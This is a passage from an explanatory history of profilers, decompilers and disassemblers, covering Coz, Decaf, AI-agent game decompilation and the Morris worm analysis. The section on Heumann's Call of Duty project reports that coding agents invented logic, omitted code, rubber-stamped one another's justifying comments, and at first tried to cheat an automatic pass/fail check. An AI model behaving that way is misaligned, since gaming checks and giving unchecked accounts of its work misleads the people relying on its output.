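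All four had the same flaw. A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which can safely pause it only at certain places, called yield points or safepoints. When a sample was due, each profiler waited for the program to reach the next yield point and recorded that location instead. In a program that alternates between a 9-millisecond calculation with no yield point and a 1-millisecond method that begins with one, the calculation takes 90% of the time. Every sample still lands in the short method, so taking more samples only makes the wrong result look more certain.

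Each profiler also disturbed the program differently, for example by changing the memory layout or starting extra threads, so the profilers could give different wrong answers. Even if they had agreed, that would not have shown they were right, because they all relied on yield points.

The researchers therefore needed a test that did not use one profiler to judge another. They inserted delays into methods and checked whether the profiles changed accordingly. If a method becomes slower by a known amount, an accurate profiler should attribute that much more time to it. The delay provides ground truth, an independently known answer, for one part of the program.

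*Improving accuracy of Java profilers* (Pendleton, 2010), a blog post about the paper, describes a working developer's experience with inaccurate profiles. Pendleton had repeatedly improved the code that a profiler singled out and seen no change in speed. At other times, changes based on instinct brought substantial gains that the profilers had not indicated. Knuth had recommended measurement because programmers' instincts were poor, but Pendleton's profilers were sometimes a worse guide than instinct.

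### Coz, a profiler that runs experiments

An accurate profile can still mislead. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of a program that runs two threads at the same time and ends when both have finished. One thread takes about 6.7 seconds and the other about 6.4. gprof attributed 55% of the time to the first and 45% to the second, which is roughly right. But removing the first thread's work would save only 0.3 seconds, or 4.5%, because the program would still wait for the second. Removing the second thread's work would save nothing.

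Programmers usually want to know what would happen if a piece of code were faster. Nobody can speed up an arbitrary line on demand, so Coz slows down everything else instead. To find out what would happen if the first thread were twice as fast, it would proceed like this:

1. While the first thread does its 6.7 seconds of work, Coz repeatedly pauses the second thread, for 3.35 seconds in total.
2. The second thread now finishes after 6.4 + 3.35 = 9.75 seconds, and the program ends.
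3. Coz subtracts the pauses, which leaves 6.4 seconds.

A real doubling of speed would give the same result. The first thread would finish after 3.35 seconds, and the program would wait for the second thread until 6.4 seconds. Curtsinger and Berger call the simulated doubling a virtual speedup and the general method causal profiling.

Coz runs many short experiments during a single execution of a program. For each one, it randomly picks a line that is currently running and a speedup between 0% and 100%. Half the experiments use a speedup of zero, as a baseline. Coz then counts how often the program passes a progress point, a place the programmer has marked as the end of a unit of work, such as a completed database query. It uses the same debug information as a debugger to match instructions to source lines. On a standard set of test programs, Coz added an average of 17.6% to the running time.

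Coz's results sometimes contradicted those of ordinary profilers. In the database library SQLite, the conventional profiler perf attributed just 0.15% of the running time to three small functions, but Coz predicted that modest improvements to them would speed up the whole program. The functions were so short that calling them indirectly added a relatively large overhead. When Curtsinger and Berger replaced the indirect calls with direct ones, a test that inserted many rows at once became 25.6% faster.

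In other programs, Coz predicted that speeding up a line would make the whole program slower. This happens when threads compete for a resource and a faster line makes them compete for it more often. In two test programs, Coz traced this competition to the code that made threads wait for one another. Replacing that code with a standard version took a one-line change and sped the programs up by 37.5% and 68.4%.

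Curtsinger and Berger improved eight programs, but they could test Coz's prediction in only two, where they could work out how much faster the line itself had become. In ferret, which searches for similar images, they moved threads from one stage of the work to others. Coz predicted a gain of 21.4%, and they measured 21.2%. gprof's output hardly changed, although the program was now a fifth faster. In dedup, which compresses files, Coz predicted 9% and they measured 8.95%. These two close matches are good evidence for the method, though Curtsinger and Berger chose the programs and made the changes themselves.

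Coz identified the lines that mattered, but programmers had to work out why. In dedup it identified a loop that searched a hash table, a structure that spreads data across numbered slots so that a program can find items quickly. A graduate student new to the code first made the table larger, which had no effect, then found that the formula for assigning items to slots used only 2.3% of them. The program therefore had to search long lists in those few slots. The student fixed this by changing three lines, and the whole job took two hours.

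### Why the check came so late

Programmers had been using gprof for 28 years when Mytkowicz and colleagues published their test of Java profilers. A programmer could have run the delay test in 1982 by slowing down a routine and looking at the profile again. But an inaccurate profile does not make a program crash or print a wrong answer, and a programmer who follows it and gets no speedup can easily blame the attempted improvement. Researchers can check an explanation of a neural network in a similar way, by changing something inside the network and observing its output.

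The flaw persisted after it was published. A 2015 QCon talk, *Profilers Are Lying Hobbitses*, warned that every profiler built on Java's official profiling interface still sampled only at safepoints. Other developers built profilers to avoid this bias. *Don't Trust Your Profiler* (Burchell, Larose and colleagues, 2023) compared six Java profilers on small programs that do exactly the same work in every run. Three of the six mostly agreed with one another, but the six as a group often disagreed about the hottest method. *Don't Blindly Trust Your Profiler* (Marr, 2023), a co-author's account of the work, adds that the same profiler could give widely different results from one run to the next, and that averaging over many runs did not always help.

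## Decompilers, from 1960 to source code rebuilt by AI

Debuggers and profilers are mostly for people who have a program's source code, while decompilers are for people who have only the binary, perhaps because the source is lost or its owner keeps it secret. Decompilers usually produce code in the programming language C.

### The first decompilers

Around 1960, programmers still disagreed about whether high-level languages, which hide the details of the processor, were good for anything but simple jobs. Most thought the idea of automatically translating machine code into such a language was a joke. *On Inverse Of Compiling* (Caudle, 1980) reports that the first decompiler came out of a friendly bet that this was infeasible. Sceptics objected that nobody could tell from the code what the programmer had had in mind. Caudle, who worked on two later decompilers, called this irrelevant because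 a program has to be unambiguous to run correctly. That answer is good enough for someone who wants to move a program to another computer, but not for someone who wants to know why the program does what it does.

Joel Donnelly and Herman Englander wrote this first decompiler, D-Neliac, in 1960 at the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego, under Maurice Halstead. It translated machine code for the Univac M-460 computer into Neliac, a language developed at the laboratory. Halstead's 1962 book, excerpted on the Program Transformation Wiki page *Neliac Decompiler*, explains that the purpose was to avoid rewriting machine-code programs with each change of computer, since a Neliac program could go through the new computer's compiler. If D-Neliac had no rule for a combination of instructions, it left them in machine language and continued.

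D-Neliac also helped find errors. A mathematician had written a statistics program in machine code and later left. The program sometimes failed, and a considerable search had not found the fault, but the decompiled version immediately showed that the program occasionally misused an index.

Through the 1960s and 1970s, companies used decompilers mainly to move programs to new machines. According to *History of Decompilation (1960-1979)*, from the same wiki, a decompiler that W. Sassaman developed in 1966 was 90% accurate, and B. C. Housel's got 88% of its statements right on six test programs in 1973. Both had an easier task than D-Neliac because they started from assembler code, which still contains names and keeps data apart from instructions.

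The remaining tenth took a lot of work because the simple cases came first and the harder ones each needed special code. Halstead studied a decompiler at Lockheed and found that closing half the remaining gap to 100% accuracy would take about as much effort as all the work so far. If this held at every stage, a team that reached 50% in one year would need two years in total to reach 75%, four to reach 87.5% and fifty to reach 99%.

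Caudle still thought decompilers saved a lot of work. The one at Sperry Univac found about 95% of the average program's blocks of instructions without help. Caudle projected that an expert could convert 150 to 320 lines a day with it, versus 20 to 100 by hand. But a single jump that the decompiler failed to follow could keep it from finding 99% of a program until a person supplied the missing link.

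### One function, step by step

In the early 1990s, Cristina Cifuentes and John Gough at Queensland University of Technology designed a decompiler called dcc as a compiler in reverse. Their paper *A Methodology for Decompilation* describes one module that deals with the processor, another that deals with the output language, and a third between them that depends on neither. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) traces most modern decompilers back to Cifuentes's 1994 dissertation.

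Suppose the shop's programmer has now written a C function that adds up the prices in an order and charges for delivery unless the sum is above 50:

```
#define DELIVERY   5
#define FREE_ABOVE 50

/* Free delivery until the courier contract ends. */
int order_total(int *prices, int count)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += prices[i];
    if (total <= FREE_ABOVE)
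        total += DELIVERY;
    return total;
}
```

Here "int" means a whole number, and "int *prices" is the memory address of the first of several whole numbers. A compiler might turn the function into 31 bytes. The decompiler's first job is to decode them, using the rules in the processor's manual:

| Position | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B8 00 00 00 00 | mov eax, 0 | Set eax to 0 |
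| 5 | B9 00 00 00 00 | mov ecx, 0 | Set ecx to 0 |
| 10 | 39 F1 | cmp ecx, esi | Compare ecx with esi |
| 12 | 7D 08 | jge 22 | If ecx is at least esi, jump to 22 |
| 14 | 03 04 8F | add eax, [rdi+rcx*4] | Add a number from memory to eax |
| 17 | 83 C1 01 | add ecx, 1 | Add 1 to ecx |
| 20 | EB F4 | jmp 10 | Jump to 10 |
| 22 | 83 F8 32 | cmp eax, 50 | Compare eax with 50 |
| 25 | 7F 03 | jg 30 | If eax is greater, jump to 30 |
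| 27 | 83 C0 05 | add eax, 5 | Add 5 to eax |
| 30 | C3 | ret | Return to the caller |

(Ecx is the lower half of rcx.) Decoding a whole binary is harder because data can be mixed in with the instructions, and nothing marks which bytes are which.

Next, the decompiler cuts the list after every jump and before every place that a jump leads to. This gives six blocks, each of which always runs from beginning to end. The blocks and the routes between them form the control-flow graph:

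| Block | Positions | What runs next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–5 | B |
| B | 10–12 | D if ecx has reached esi, otherwise C |
| C | 14–20 | B |
| D | 22–25 | F if eax is above 50, otherwise E |
| E | 27 | F |
| F | 30 | The caller |

Data-flow analysis then follows each value from the instruction that sets it to the instructions that use it. The function reads rdi and esi without setting them first, so they must be its inputs. Callers look for a result in eax, so the function probably returns whatever eax holds at the end. The decompiler merges the comparison at 22 and the jump at 25 into one condition, "eax is greater than 50". It can then replace the registers with variables.

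A decompiler can guess wrongly that a function returns a value, because the eax register always holds something, whether or not the caller uses it. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) shows a function that originally returned nothing but returns a value in its decompiled form.

To recover types, the decompiler looks at how the function uses each value. The function uses rdi as an address, reads from it in steps of four bytes and adds the values as whole numbers, which suggests an array of four-byte integers. The jumps "jge" and "jg" are for numbers that can be negative, so the integers are signed. Often the evidence fits more than one type. As Shypula and colleagues point out, an array of two integers and a record with two integer fields can compile to identical code.

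In the last step, structuring, the decompiler looks for shapes in the control-flow graph that match the constructs of C. Blocks B and C form a cycle with a single way in, which makes them a loop. Because a variable starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time, the loop can be a "for" loop. Blocks D, E and F form an "if". With generic names of the kind that dcc used, the output might be:

```
int proc1(int *arg1, int arg2)
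{
    int var1 = 0;
    for (int var2 = 0; var2 < arg2; var2++)
        var1 += arg1[var2];
    if (var1 <= 50)
        var1 += 5;
    return var1;
}
```

This does the same as the original on every input, and a C programmer can read it in a few seconds. But the binary no longer contains the name "order_total", or any sign that the numbers are prices. The compiler replaced DELIVERY and FREE_ABOVE with 5 and 50 before it generated any instructions. It also discarded the comment, so nobody can learn from the binary that free delivery was a temporary offer. A person who knows that the program belongs to a shop might well guess what the 5 is for, but they couldn't work out when the courier's contract ends.

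### Why usable tools took so long

One reason is that no decompiler can handle every program. Cifuentes and Gough explain that a method for always telling instructions from data would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer that question. Caudle gives the example of a two-line program that reads a number from a file and jumps to the place in the code with that number. Its possible paths depend on the file, so analyzing the code can't reveal them.

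Optimising compilers also made decompilation harder. Some early decompilers looked for the sequences of instructions that a particular compiler produced for each kind of statement, but this failed when an optimising compiler reordered the instructions or inserted another between them. The more robust methods came from the theory of optimising compilers, which also have to work out where values come from and where they are used.

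Expectations were also high, because someone moving a program to a new machine needs all of it to work. A decompiler that gets 90% of the program right still leaves a lot to finish by hand. Caudle thought that beyond some point, making a decompiler more general no longer made economic sense.

The Hex-Rays decompiler, which *History of Decompilation (2000-present)* dates to 2007, had a more modest aim. Its author, Ilfak Guilfanov, stressed that its output was meant to help people understand a function more quickly, not to be compiled again. Guilfanov had already written IDA Pro, a popular disassembler (a tool that does only the decoding step) that let users correct mistakes by hand. Hex-Rays relied on IDA Pro to separate code from data and to find where functions began, so it avoided the part of the problem that nobody can solve in general. In 2019, the US National Security Agency released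 Ghidra, which includes a comparable decompiler, for free.

| Decompiler | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| D-Neliac, 1960 | Translate machine code for the M-460 into Neliac | Left unfamiliar combinations of instructions in machine language |
| dcc, 1994 | Read DOS programs without an assembler listing, recover loops and branches, write C | Did not fully cover the instructions of Intel's 32-bit processors |
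| Boomerang, 2002 | Infer types by following the flow of data | Worked only on small "toy" programs |
| Hex-Rays, 2007 | Decompile most functions in a fraction of a second | At first covered one family of processors; output not meant for recompiling |
| Ghidra, 2019 | Cover many processors, with its own source code open to all | Output hard to read, and often won't compile without additions |

### What decompilers get wrong, and what readers prefer

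The shop function is an easy case. In one of the pairs that Dramko and colleagues studied, the original line is `encoder->end = buffer + size`, and the decompiled one is `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`. Both store the same sum in the same place, but the decompiled line identifies that place only as 8 bytes past some address.

The researchers compared 235 functions from open-source C programs with the output of four decompilers, including Hex-Rays and Ghidra. They found more than a thousand problems, not counting wrong names, which were too numerous to label. They sorted the problems into 15 main categories. Some, such as the extra return value, change what the code does, while others only make it harder to read. Many would disappear if the decompiler had the right types. Fixing others, such as missing names, takes information that isn't in the binary, so a tool can only guess from what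 programmers usually write.

Decompilers did far better on Java. Compiled Java files normally keep the names and types of a program's parts, and when the researchers decompiled 25 Java functions, they found few problems to classify. The difference suggests that decompilers, like debuggers, depend heavily on what the compiler leaves in the file.

The readability of decompiled code is harder to judge. Programmers often dislike "goto", a statement that jumps to another part of a function, because it makes the order of events hard to follow. DREAM++, a research decompiler by Khaled Yakdan and colleagues, avoided gotos entirely, which made its output longer, and did well in its developers' own user survey. Enders, Behner and colleagues then rebuilt it in *dewolf* and tested the result in three surveys of their own, with 135 complete responses in all.

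In the first survey, each participant saw one decompiler's version of a short recursive function and had to work out what it returned for given inputs. Enders and colleagues found no serious differences in comprehension between their version of DREAM++, Hex-Rays and Ghidra. They then made many small improvements to their version, including simpler conditions and fewer variables, and called the new decompiler dewolf. In the third survey, participants ranked the output of dewolf, Hex-Rays and Ghidra for another function, and 83% put dewolf first while 81% put Ghidra last. The ranking covered only one function, which the researchers wrote for the survey, and did not test whether participants understood dewolf's version better.

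Participants also often preferred versions that departed from the structure of the machine code, as long as the code behaved the same way. Such versions are harder to check for correctness by eye, because a reader can't match them to the instructions piece by piece.

### Recompiling as a test

Enders and colleagues checked the correctness of dewolf's output by recompiling it and running the original and recompiled binaries on many automatically generated inputs. They had to leave out functions that called other functions or used global variables or structured data, since these often failed to compile. Even so, the tests exposed errors in types and number conversions that the researchers say they would not otherwise have found. Passing such tests doesn't show that two programs agree on untested inputs.

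Hobbyists who rebuild old video games use a stricter test. In matching decompilation, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains, they try to write C code that produces exactly the same bytes as the published game when compiled with the original compiler and settings. If the bytes match, the processor will carry out the same instructions, so the recovered source is correct for every input, and nobody has to choose test cases or know what the game is supposed to do.

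For the shop function, the test would accept "proc1" if it compiled to the same 31 bytes. Changing the last 5 to a 6 would change one byte, and the test would fail. It would also fail for harmless changes, such as an equivalent calculation that led the compiler to use a different register, so the test rejects many correct programs, though it doesn't accept wrong ones.

Matching bytes don't show whether names and comments are right, however, because renaming "proc1" to "count_sheep" would not change the bytes of the function. Simon Willison quotes a description of matching for the Nintendo 64, a games console from 1996. Besides producing the right bytes, the code should look like something a developer of that time could plausibly have written, which people have to judge for themselves.

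The test also requires the original compiler, or one that behaves identically. Researchers who decompile small transformers into readable programs can't run it, because no compiler turns those programs back into the same weights.

Matching used to be slow, and volunteers could spend hours adjusting one function until it compiled to the same bytes as the original. By the time of Software Engineering Daily's *N64 Hackers* (2024), they had still finished decompiling Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, and had built shared tools and a website for working on functions together.

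### Neural decompilers and Decaf

A decompiler can only guess at names, so researchers have trained neural networks to do the guessing. Training examples are easy to make, because anyone can compile open-source code and pair each binary with its source. The results are pleasant to read but can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

Shypula and colleagues give the example of a function called createDimensions, which takes a whole number and finds two whole numbers that multiply to give it. For 12 it returns 4 and 3, and for 7 it returns 7 and 1. LLM4Decompile, an earlier neural decompiler, produced a short, tidy version that left out the check on the product. That version still returns 4 and 3 for 12, but it returns 3 and 2 for 7. Ghidra's version is correct, but it is full of names like "iVar2" and harder to follow.

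Their own system, Decaf, starts from Ghidra's output and handles each function as follows:

1. A language model writes 32 different candidates for the source code.
2. A compiler compiles each one, and the system discards those that fail.
3. If a candidate's bytes match the original's, the system chooses it.
4. Otherwise, a second language model compares each candidate's machine code with the original's and picks the one most likely to do the same thing.

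For createDimensions, Decaf chose a correct candidate. It had named the function "get_shape" and given it an image with rows and columns, although the original doesn't mention images. Comparing machine code can't detect this, because the binary contains no evidence of whether the function deals with images.

The researchers tested Decaf on functions from open-source projects, compiled with optimisation and stripped of names. The last column below shows how much of the decompiled text would have to change to match the original source, so lower is better.

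| Method | Passed all tests | Identical bytes | Distance from original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, the best earlier neural model | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Ghidra, with missing declarations added | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |
| Decaf's model, one candidate | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, choosing from 32 candidates | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |

Decaf improves greatly on earlier neural models, but Ghidra was nearly as correct once the researchers supplied the declarations its output lacked. Decaf's main contribution is to combine that level of correctness with code closer to what a programmer would write. Its rate of identical bytes is slightly inflated, because the comparison ignores bytes that depend on where other parts of the program end up in memory. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss some errors, and that the functions they tested may be simpler than those reverse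 engineers usually face.

Another of their experiments shows how far the output still is from real source code. They took functions with known security flaws that an automatic scanner could find in the original source. The scanner found 0.8% of those flaws in Ghidra's output and 17.6% in Decaf's.

Decaf also needs the right compiler. When the researchers compiled the candidates with Clang instead of the original GCC, none of them matched byte for byte, and the share that passed the tests fell to 70.5%.

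### Commercial games in 2026

Decaf worked on single functions, while hobbyists were giving whole games to general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that can run tools and work through a task by themselves. In December 2025, Willison passed on a report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had greatly sped up the decompilation of a Nintendo 64 game. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes another project, which used Claude Code to start on a Game Boy Advance game from 2001 and had decompiled 51% of its code at the time of writing. The agent also found a hidden feature that had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

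*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) is a first-hand account of a larger attempt. Maurice Heumann and several helpers wanted to rebuild a popular shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). In the first month, three agents decompiled functions while a fourth reviewed their work, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, so the project seemed to be going well.

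The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with much slower table searches. The reviewing agent approved many of these changes because it accepted the comments the other agents had written to justify them, instead of checking the original. Heumann blames the lack of any objective definition of "correct". The project also aimed to modernise the game, so a difference from the original was not necessarily a mistake.

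Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each function with the original and returned only "pass" or "fail". According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann wrote that the game was fully playable and estimated that the work had used 600 to 700 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

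Other projects, including GoldenEye 007 and Halo, reached milestones that autumn. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, which had tracked the progress of matching projects since 2024, announced that it was closing its public index. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator, known as Encounter, says that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that it was no longer possible to keep track of which projects were mainly the work of people. According to Encounter, some newcomers copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them, without contributing anything to the originals.

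The site's progress bars were meant to motivate volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Encounter complained that they had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who just wanted to see the figure rise. The percentage still measured how much of a game matched, but it was no longer a sign that somebody had read and understood the code.

### How much the automatic check explains

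TechSpot credits much of the speed to the pass-or-fail test, since an agent can try again for hours without a person grading each attempt. Decaf's experiments allow a rough estimate of what such checking adds. Shypula and colleagues also let the model choose among its 32 candidates by its own confidence, without compiling them. They did the same with the older LLM4Decompile:

| Functions that passed all tests | Decaf's model | LLM4Decompile |
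|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 59.1% | 24.0% |
| 32 candidates, chosen by confidence | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| 32 candidates, chosen by compiling and comparing | 83.9% | 73.5% |

In both cases, about four fifths of the improvement came from compiling the candidates and comparing the machine code. The older model did better with this check than the newer one did without it. Heumann's experience suggests the same, but is weaker evidence because the team also changed other things during those three months.

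But volunteers had used this check for years before 2026, and still needed years to decompile a game. Schulte and colleagues had even automated the search for exact matches with genetic programming, which makes small changes to pieces of code and keeps the best. Random changes rarely produce a plausible C function, though, and the check can only select from the attempts it is given. By 2026 the attempts had improved. Encounter found the latest models much better at following complex instructions, writing natural code and using leftover names and debug information.

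Earlier human work also helped. TechSpot notes that volunteers had already worked for five or six years on many of the games in the headlines, and that AI was largely finishing the last part, where such projects had tended to stall. The agents could also use mature tools. Heumann's agents used IDA Pro almost throughout, so they did not have to decode the game's instructions from scratch.

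## Reading programs without source code: the Morris worm and everyday practice

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself from computer to computer across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in Berkeley's version of the operating system UNIX. Some machines ran so many copies that they became unusable. The program became known as the Morris worm, after its author, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. Administrators feared that it was also altering files or would do damage later. To find out, they had to read the program's binary, because they didn't have its source code.

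### How two universities took the worm apart

In a single night, from Thursday 3 to Friday 4 November, teams at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley worked out how most of the worm operated. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe the work at MIT, in which they both took part.

The worm was hard to catch because it deleted its own file once it was running and prevented the system from saving its memory after a crash. Two members of the MIT team, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, still managed to get the binary and a copy of its memory from a machine where it was active. According to the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, they soon worked out how the worm disguised its text. It flipped the first and last bits of every character, so "sh", normally stored as the bytes 73 68, became F2 E9. Flipping the same bits again restores the text. By 9 pm on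 Thursday, Ts'o had written a program that decoded everything except the worm's list of likely passwords, which used a slightly different mask.

Zanarotti and Ts'o also found the address of a computer at Berkeley called ernie. The team thought it saw messages going there, until Tim Shepard searched his records of network traffic and found nothing unusual. The decompiled code later showed that the worm opened one kind of connection and then tried to send its message by a method meant for another kind, so nothing left the machine. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, suggests that the worm's author may have wanted to cast suspicion on Berkeley or may have planned to collect the messages later, and the code is consistent with both explanations.

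Serious decompiling at MIT began after midnight. Mark Eichin, who had recently reverse engineered the contents of some memory chips, divided the worm's routines among the team. The chronology records their progress:

| Friday, Eastern time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1:55 am | Eichin finds the first bug in the worm |
| 2:04 am | Zanarotti has a C version of the main module that compiles |
| 2:45 am | Eichin starts on a routine that has puzzled the Berkeley team |
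| 3:06 am | Ts'o works out that another routine builds a table of machines to attack |
| 3:28 am | Eichin finishes the puzzling routine |
| 3:40 am | John Kohl gets the worm running on a test network |
| 5:45 am | MIT and Berkeley exchange code |

The test network let the team watch which machines the worm tried to contact. They had set up the network by 1 am, but couldn't get the worm to run there until they had decompiled enough of it to know what settings it needed at the start.

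At Berkeley, decompiling began on Thursday evening when Dave Pare arrived with his own tools. Seeley reports in *A Tour of the Worm* that by 9 am Eastern time on Friday the team had disassembled almost all of the worm and decompiled most of it. A week later, Berkeley had a complete, commented version of more than 3,200 lines of C.

### What the teams already knew

Eichin and Rochlis concluded that tools had mattered less than one would expect. Most of the decompiling required only a disassembler and a processor manual. They thought the UNIX source code was more important, and every site that made real progress had it. Most of these sites were universities with UNIX experts on staff, so it is hard to tell how much the source code helped and how much the experts who knew it did.

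The teams knew a lot about the worm before they read its instructions. They could look up what each instruction did in the manual. Internal evidence showed that the author had written the worm in C, so the teams knew what kinds of loops and conditions to look for. The worm relied on UNIX for much of its work, and the teams could also look up the parts of UNIX it used. Some of the author's names for routines had survived in the binary, and the teams made up names for the rest.

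This familiarity could also mislead them. At 3:17 am, Ts'o and Hal Birkeland mistook the worm's password-encrypting routine for the standard one from the C library. It was a rewritten version that ran nine times as fast. Spafford thought someone other than the worm's author had probably written it, because it was much better than the rest of the code.

Spafford compared three reconstructions of the worm, two in C and one in assembly language, and found that they agreed in all but the most minor details. One of the C versions also compiled to almost exactly the original binary, which is close to the test that hobbyists now use for old games. Spafford concluded with some certainty that the worm did not destroy data or send stolen information anywhere. Watching the worm run for a few days could not have established this, because a harmful routine might have been set to start months later. Spafford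 also pointed out that nobody had compared copies of the worm from different sites, so its author could in principle have released a second, more harmful version.

Even with a readable version of every routine, researchers could not immediately explain the worm's behaviour as a whole. On Friday morning, the MIT team knew that the worm was harmless to data but had no idea why it had spread so fast. By the end of the month, Spafford could explain why so many copies piled up on one machine. When two copies met, one was supposed to quit, but it kept guessing passwords for some time first, and one copy in seven never took part in the check for other copies.

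### Why no disassembler can be perfect

The MIT and Berkeley teams could correct their disassemblers' mistakes by hand. No disassembler can avoid every mistake, because a binary stores both instructions and data as bytes. If the shop's program contains the word "total" for printing on receipts, its binary includes the bytes 74 6F 74 61 6C. As instructions, these would mean "jump 111 bytes ahead if the last two values compared were equal", "jump 97 bytes ahead if they were equal" and "read a byte from a hardware device". This sequence would be odd in a real program, but all three instructions are valid.

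A disassembler can also start in the wrong place. In the shop's function, the bytes 03 04 8F add a price to the total. A disassembler that starts one byte late reads 04 8F, which adds 143 to the lowest byte of eax. It then reads the next instruction correctly, because that instruction begins right after the 8F. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) notes that disassembly for this family of processors tends to return to the correct instruction boundaries, though the wrong instruction stays in the listing.

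Researchers were already working on these problems when Horspool and Marovac (1980), in *An approach to the problem of detranslation of computer programs*, discussed disassembly and decompilation. The connection with the halting problem, which Cifuentes and Gough pointed out, follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose that someone has built a disassembler that is always right about which bytes are instructions.
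2. Take any program, and make it jump to the bytes 83 C0 05 when it has finished its work.
3. If the program finishes, the processor runs those bytes, so they are instructions. If the program goes on forever, the processor never reaches them.
4. The disassembler's answer about the three bytes therefore reveals whether the program ever finishes. But no method can determine this for every program, so the disassembler cannot exist.

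Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those that have the same answer for all programs. No method can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, or whether it adds 5 to every price. The proof uses the same trick. If the instructions for deleting a file come after some other program that deletes nothing, the file is deleted only if that program finishes.

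The theorem applies to source code as well as to binaries, and it rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still answer such questions about a particular program, as Spafford did for the worm. Approximate methods can also be useful. Keppel (1996) made this point in a newsgroup post about finding every place a program can jump to, a problem he believed was as hard as the halting problem in general.

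### How accurate disassemblers are

Disassemblers work in two main ways. A linear sweep starts at the beginning of the code and decodes one instruction after another, so it misses little but can mistake data for instructions. Recursive descent starts where the program starts and follows its jumps and calls, so it usually skips data. But the program computes some jump addresses as it runs, and if the disassembler can't work one out, it may miss the code there.

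Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested such tools on 3,788 binaries. They compiled the programs themselves and recorded which bytes were instructions, which gave them ground truth. The table shows results for Linux programs compiled at the common optimisation level O2:

| Tool | Reported instructions that were correct | Real instructions found, average | Real instructions found, worst program |
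|---|---|---|---|
| objdump (linear sweep) | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| angr (recursive descent, then a sweep of the gaps) | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.23% |
| IDA Pro (recursive descent) | 99.99% | 99.95% | 98.15% |
| Ghidra (recursive descent) | 99.99% | 94.90% | 51.31% |
| radare2 (recursive descent) | 99.99% | 78.80% | 8.55% |

The best tools were nearly perfect on most programs, but some results were much worse than average. For OpenSSL, an encryption library with a lot of data among its code, almost 15% of the instructions objdump reported were wrong.

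Much of the tools' success also came from guesswork. Strict recursive descent missed about half of the code on average. To find the rest, most tools search for patterns that typically appear at the start of a function, but these vary with the compiler and its settings. Even so, four of the open-source tools found fewer than 80% of functions.

Pang and colleagues made the tools' task easier by marking where each program's main function began. They also used only programs from ordinary compilers and left out any that someone had deliberately made hard to read. The tools have changed since 2020, so the ranking may have changed too.

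In practice, people disassemble programs whose source code they don't have, so they can't check the result as Pang and colleagues did. Wijayadi and colleagues partly solved this problem by running the binary and recording every instruction the processor executed. These instructions are certainly code, so a disassembler that leaves one out has made a mistake. The method raises no false alarms, but it can't detect errors in parts of the program that didn't run. The researchers used it to find many errors in five popular tools, including IDA Pro and Ghidra.

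A human reader can often tolerate such errors, but they matter more when another program uses the disassembly. Suppose a security tool checks whether one part of a program can call a sensitive function. If the disassembler has missed the call, the tool will report that the program is safe.

### How experts read a binary

Most binaries that people take apart are much larger than the worm, and nobody reads them from beginning to end. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied how 16 experienced reverse engineers decide what to read. Most chose a program they had recently analysed, which had taken them from several hours to weeks, and retraced their analysis on a shared screen while an interviewer asked questions. Three used practice programs because their real work was confidential.

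The participants usually began by looking for an overview. Fifteen listed the pieces of text in the binary and the system functions it called. One ran a program, saw a message about the limits of the free version, and searched the binary for that message because the code that checked the licence was probably nearby.

They then skimmed the parts that looked promising for what Votipka and colleagues call beacons, patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. One participant had started to read a function line by line when he saw that it counted from 0 to 51. He concluded that it dealt with a deck of cards and stopped reading. None of the participants read more than 50 lines of code in full detail.

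When participants had a specific guess, they tested it, and 13 did so by running the program under chosen conditions. One participant thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded a public version of Blowfish and ran both programs on a file of zeros to see if the results matched. This is a good test of what a routine computes, but it would not have caught MIT's mistake about the worm's password routine, because that routine produced the same results as the library version by a faster method.

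Nine participants used decompilers, though they knew the output could be wrong. One said that "Hex-Rays is only wrong in specific ways", and that he suspected the decompiler when its output seemed to contain an endless loop. Fourteen renamed variables as they worked, which gradually replaced some of the information the compiler had thrown away.

The study describes what these people did but didn't measure how well it worked. The interviews took place in late 2018 and early 2019, before AI agents could do much of this reading. An agent can decompile every function in a game, as Heumann's did, so people may no longer need to be so selective, though they still have to decide which parts of the result to check.

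### Yona's advice, and how far it applies to networks

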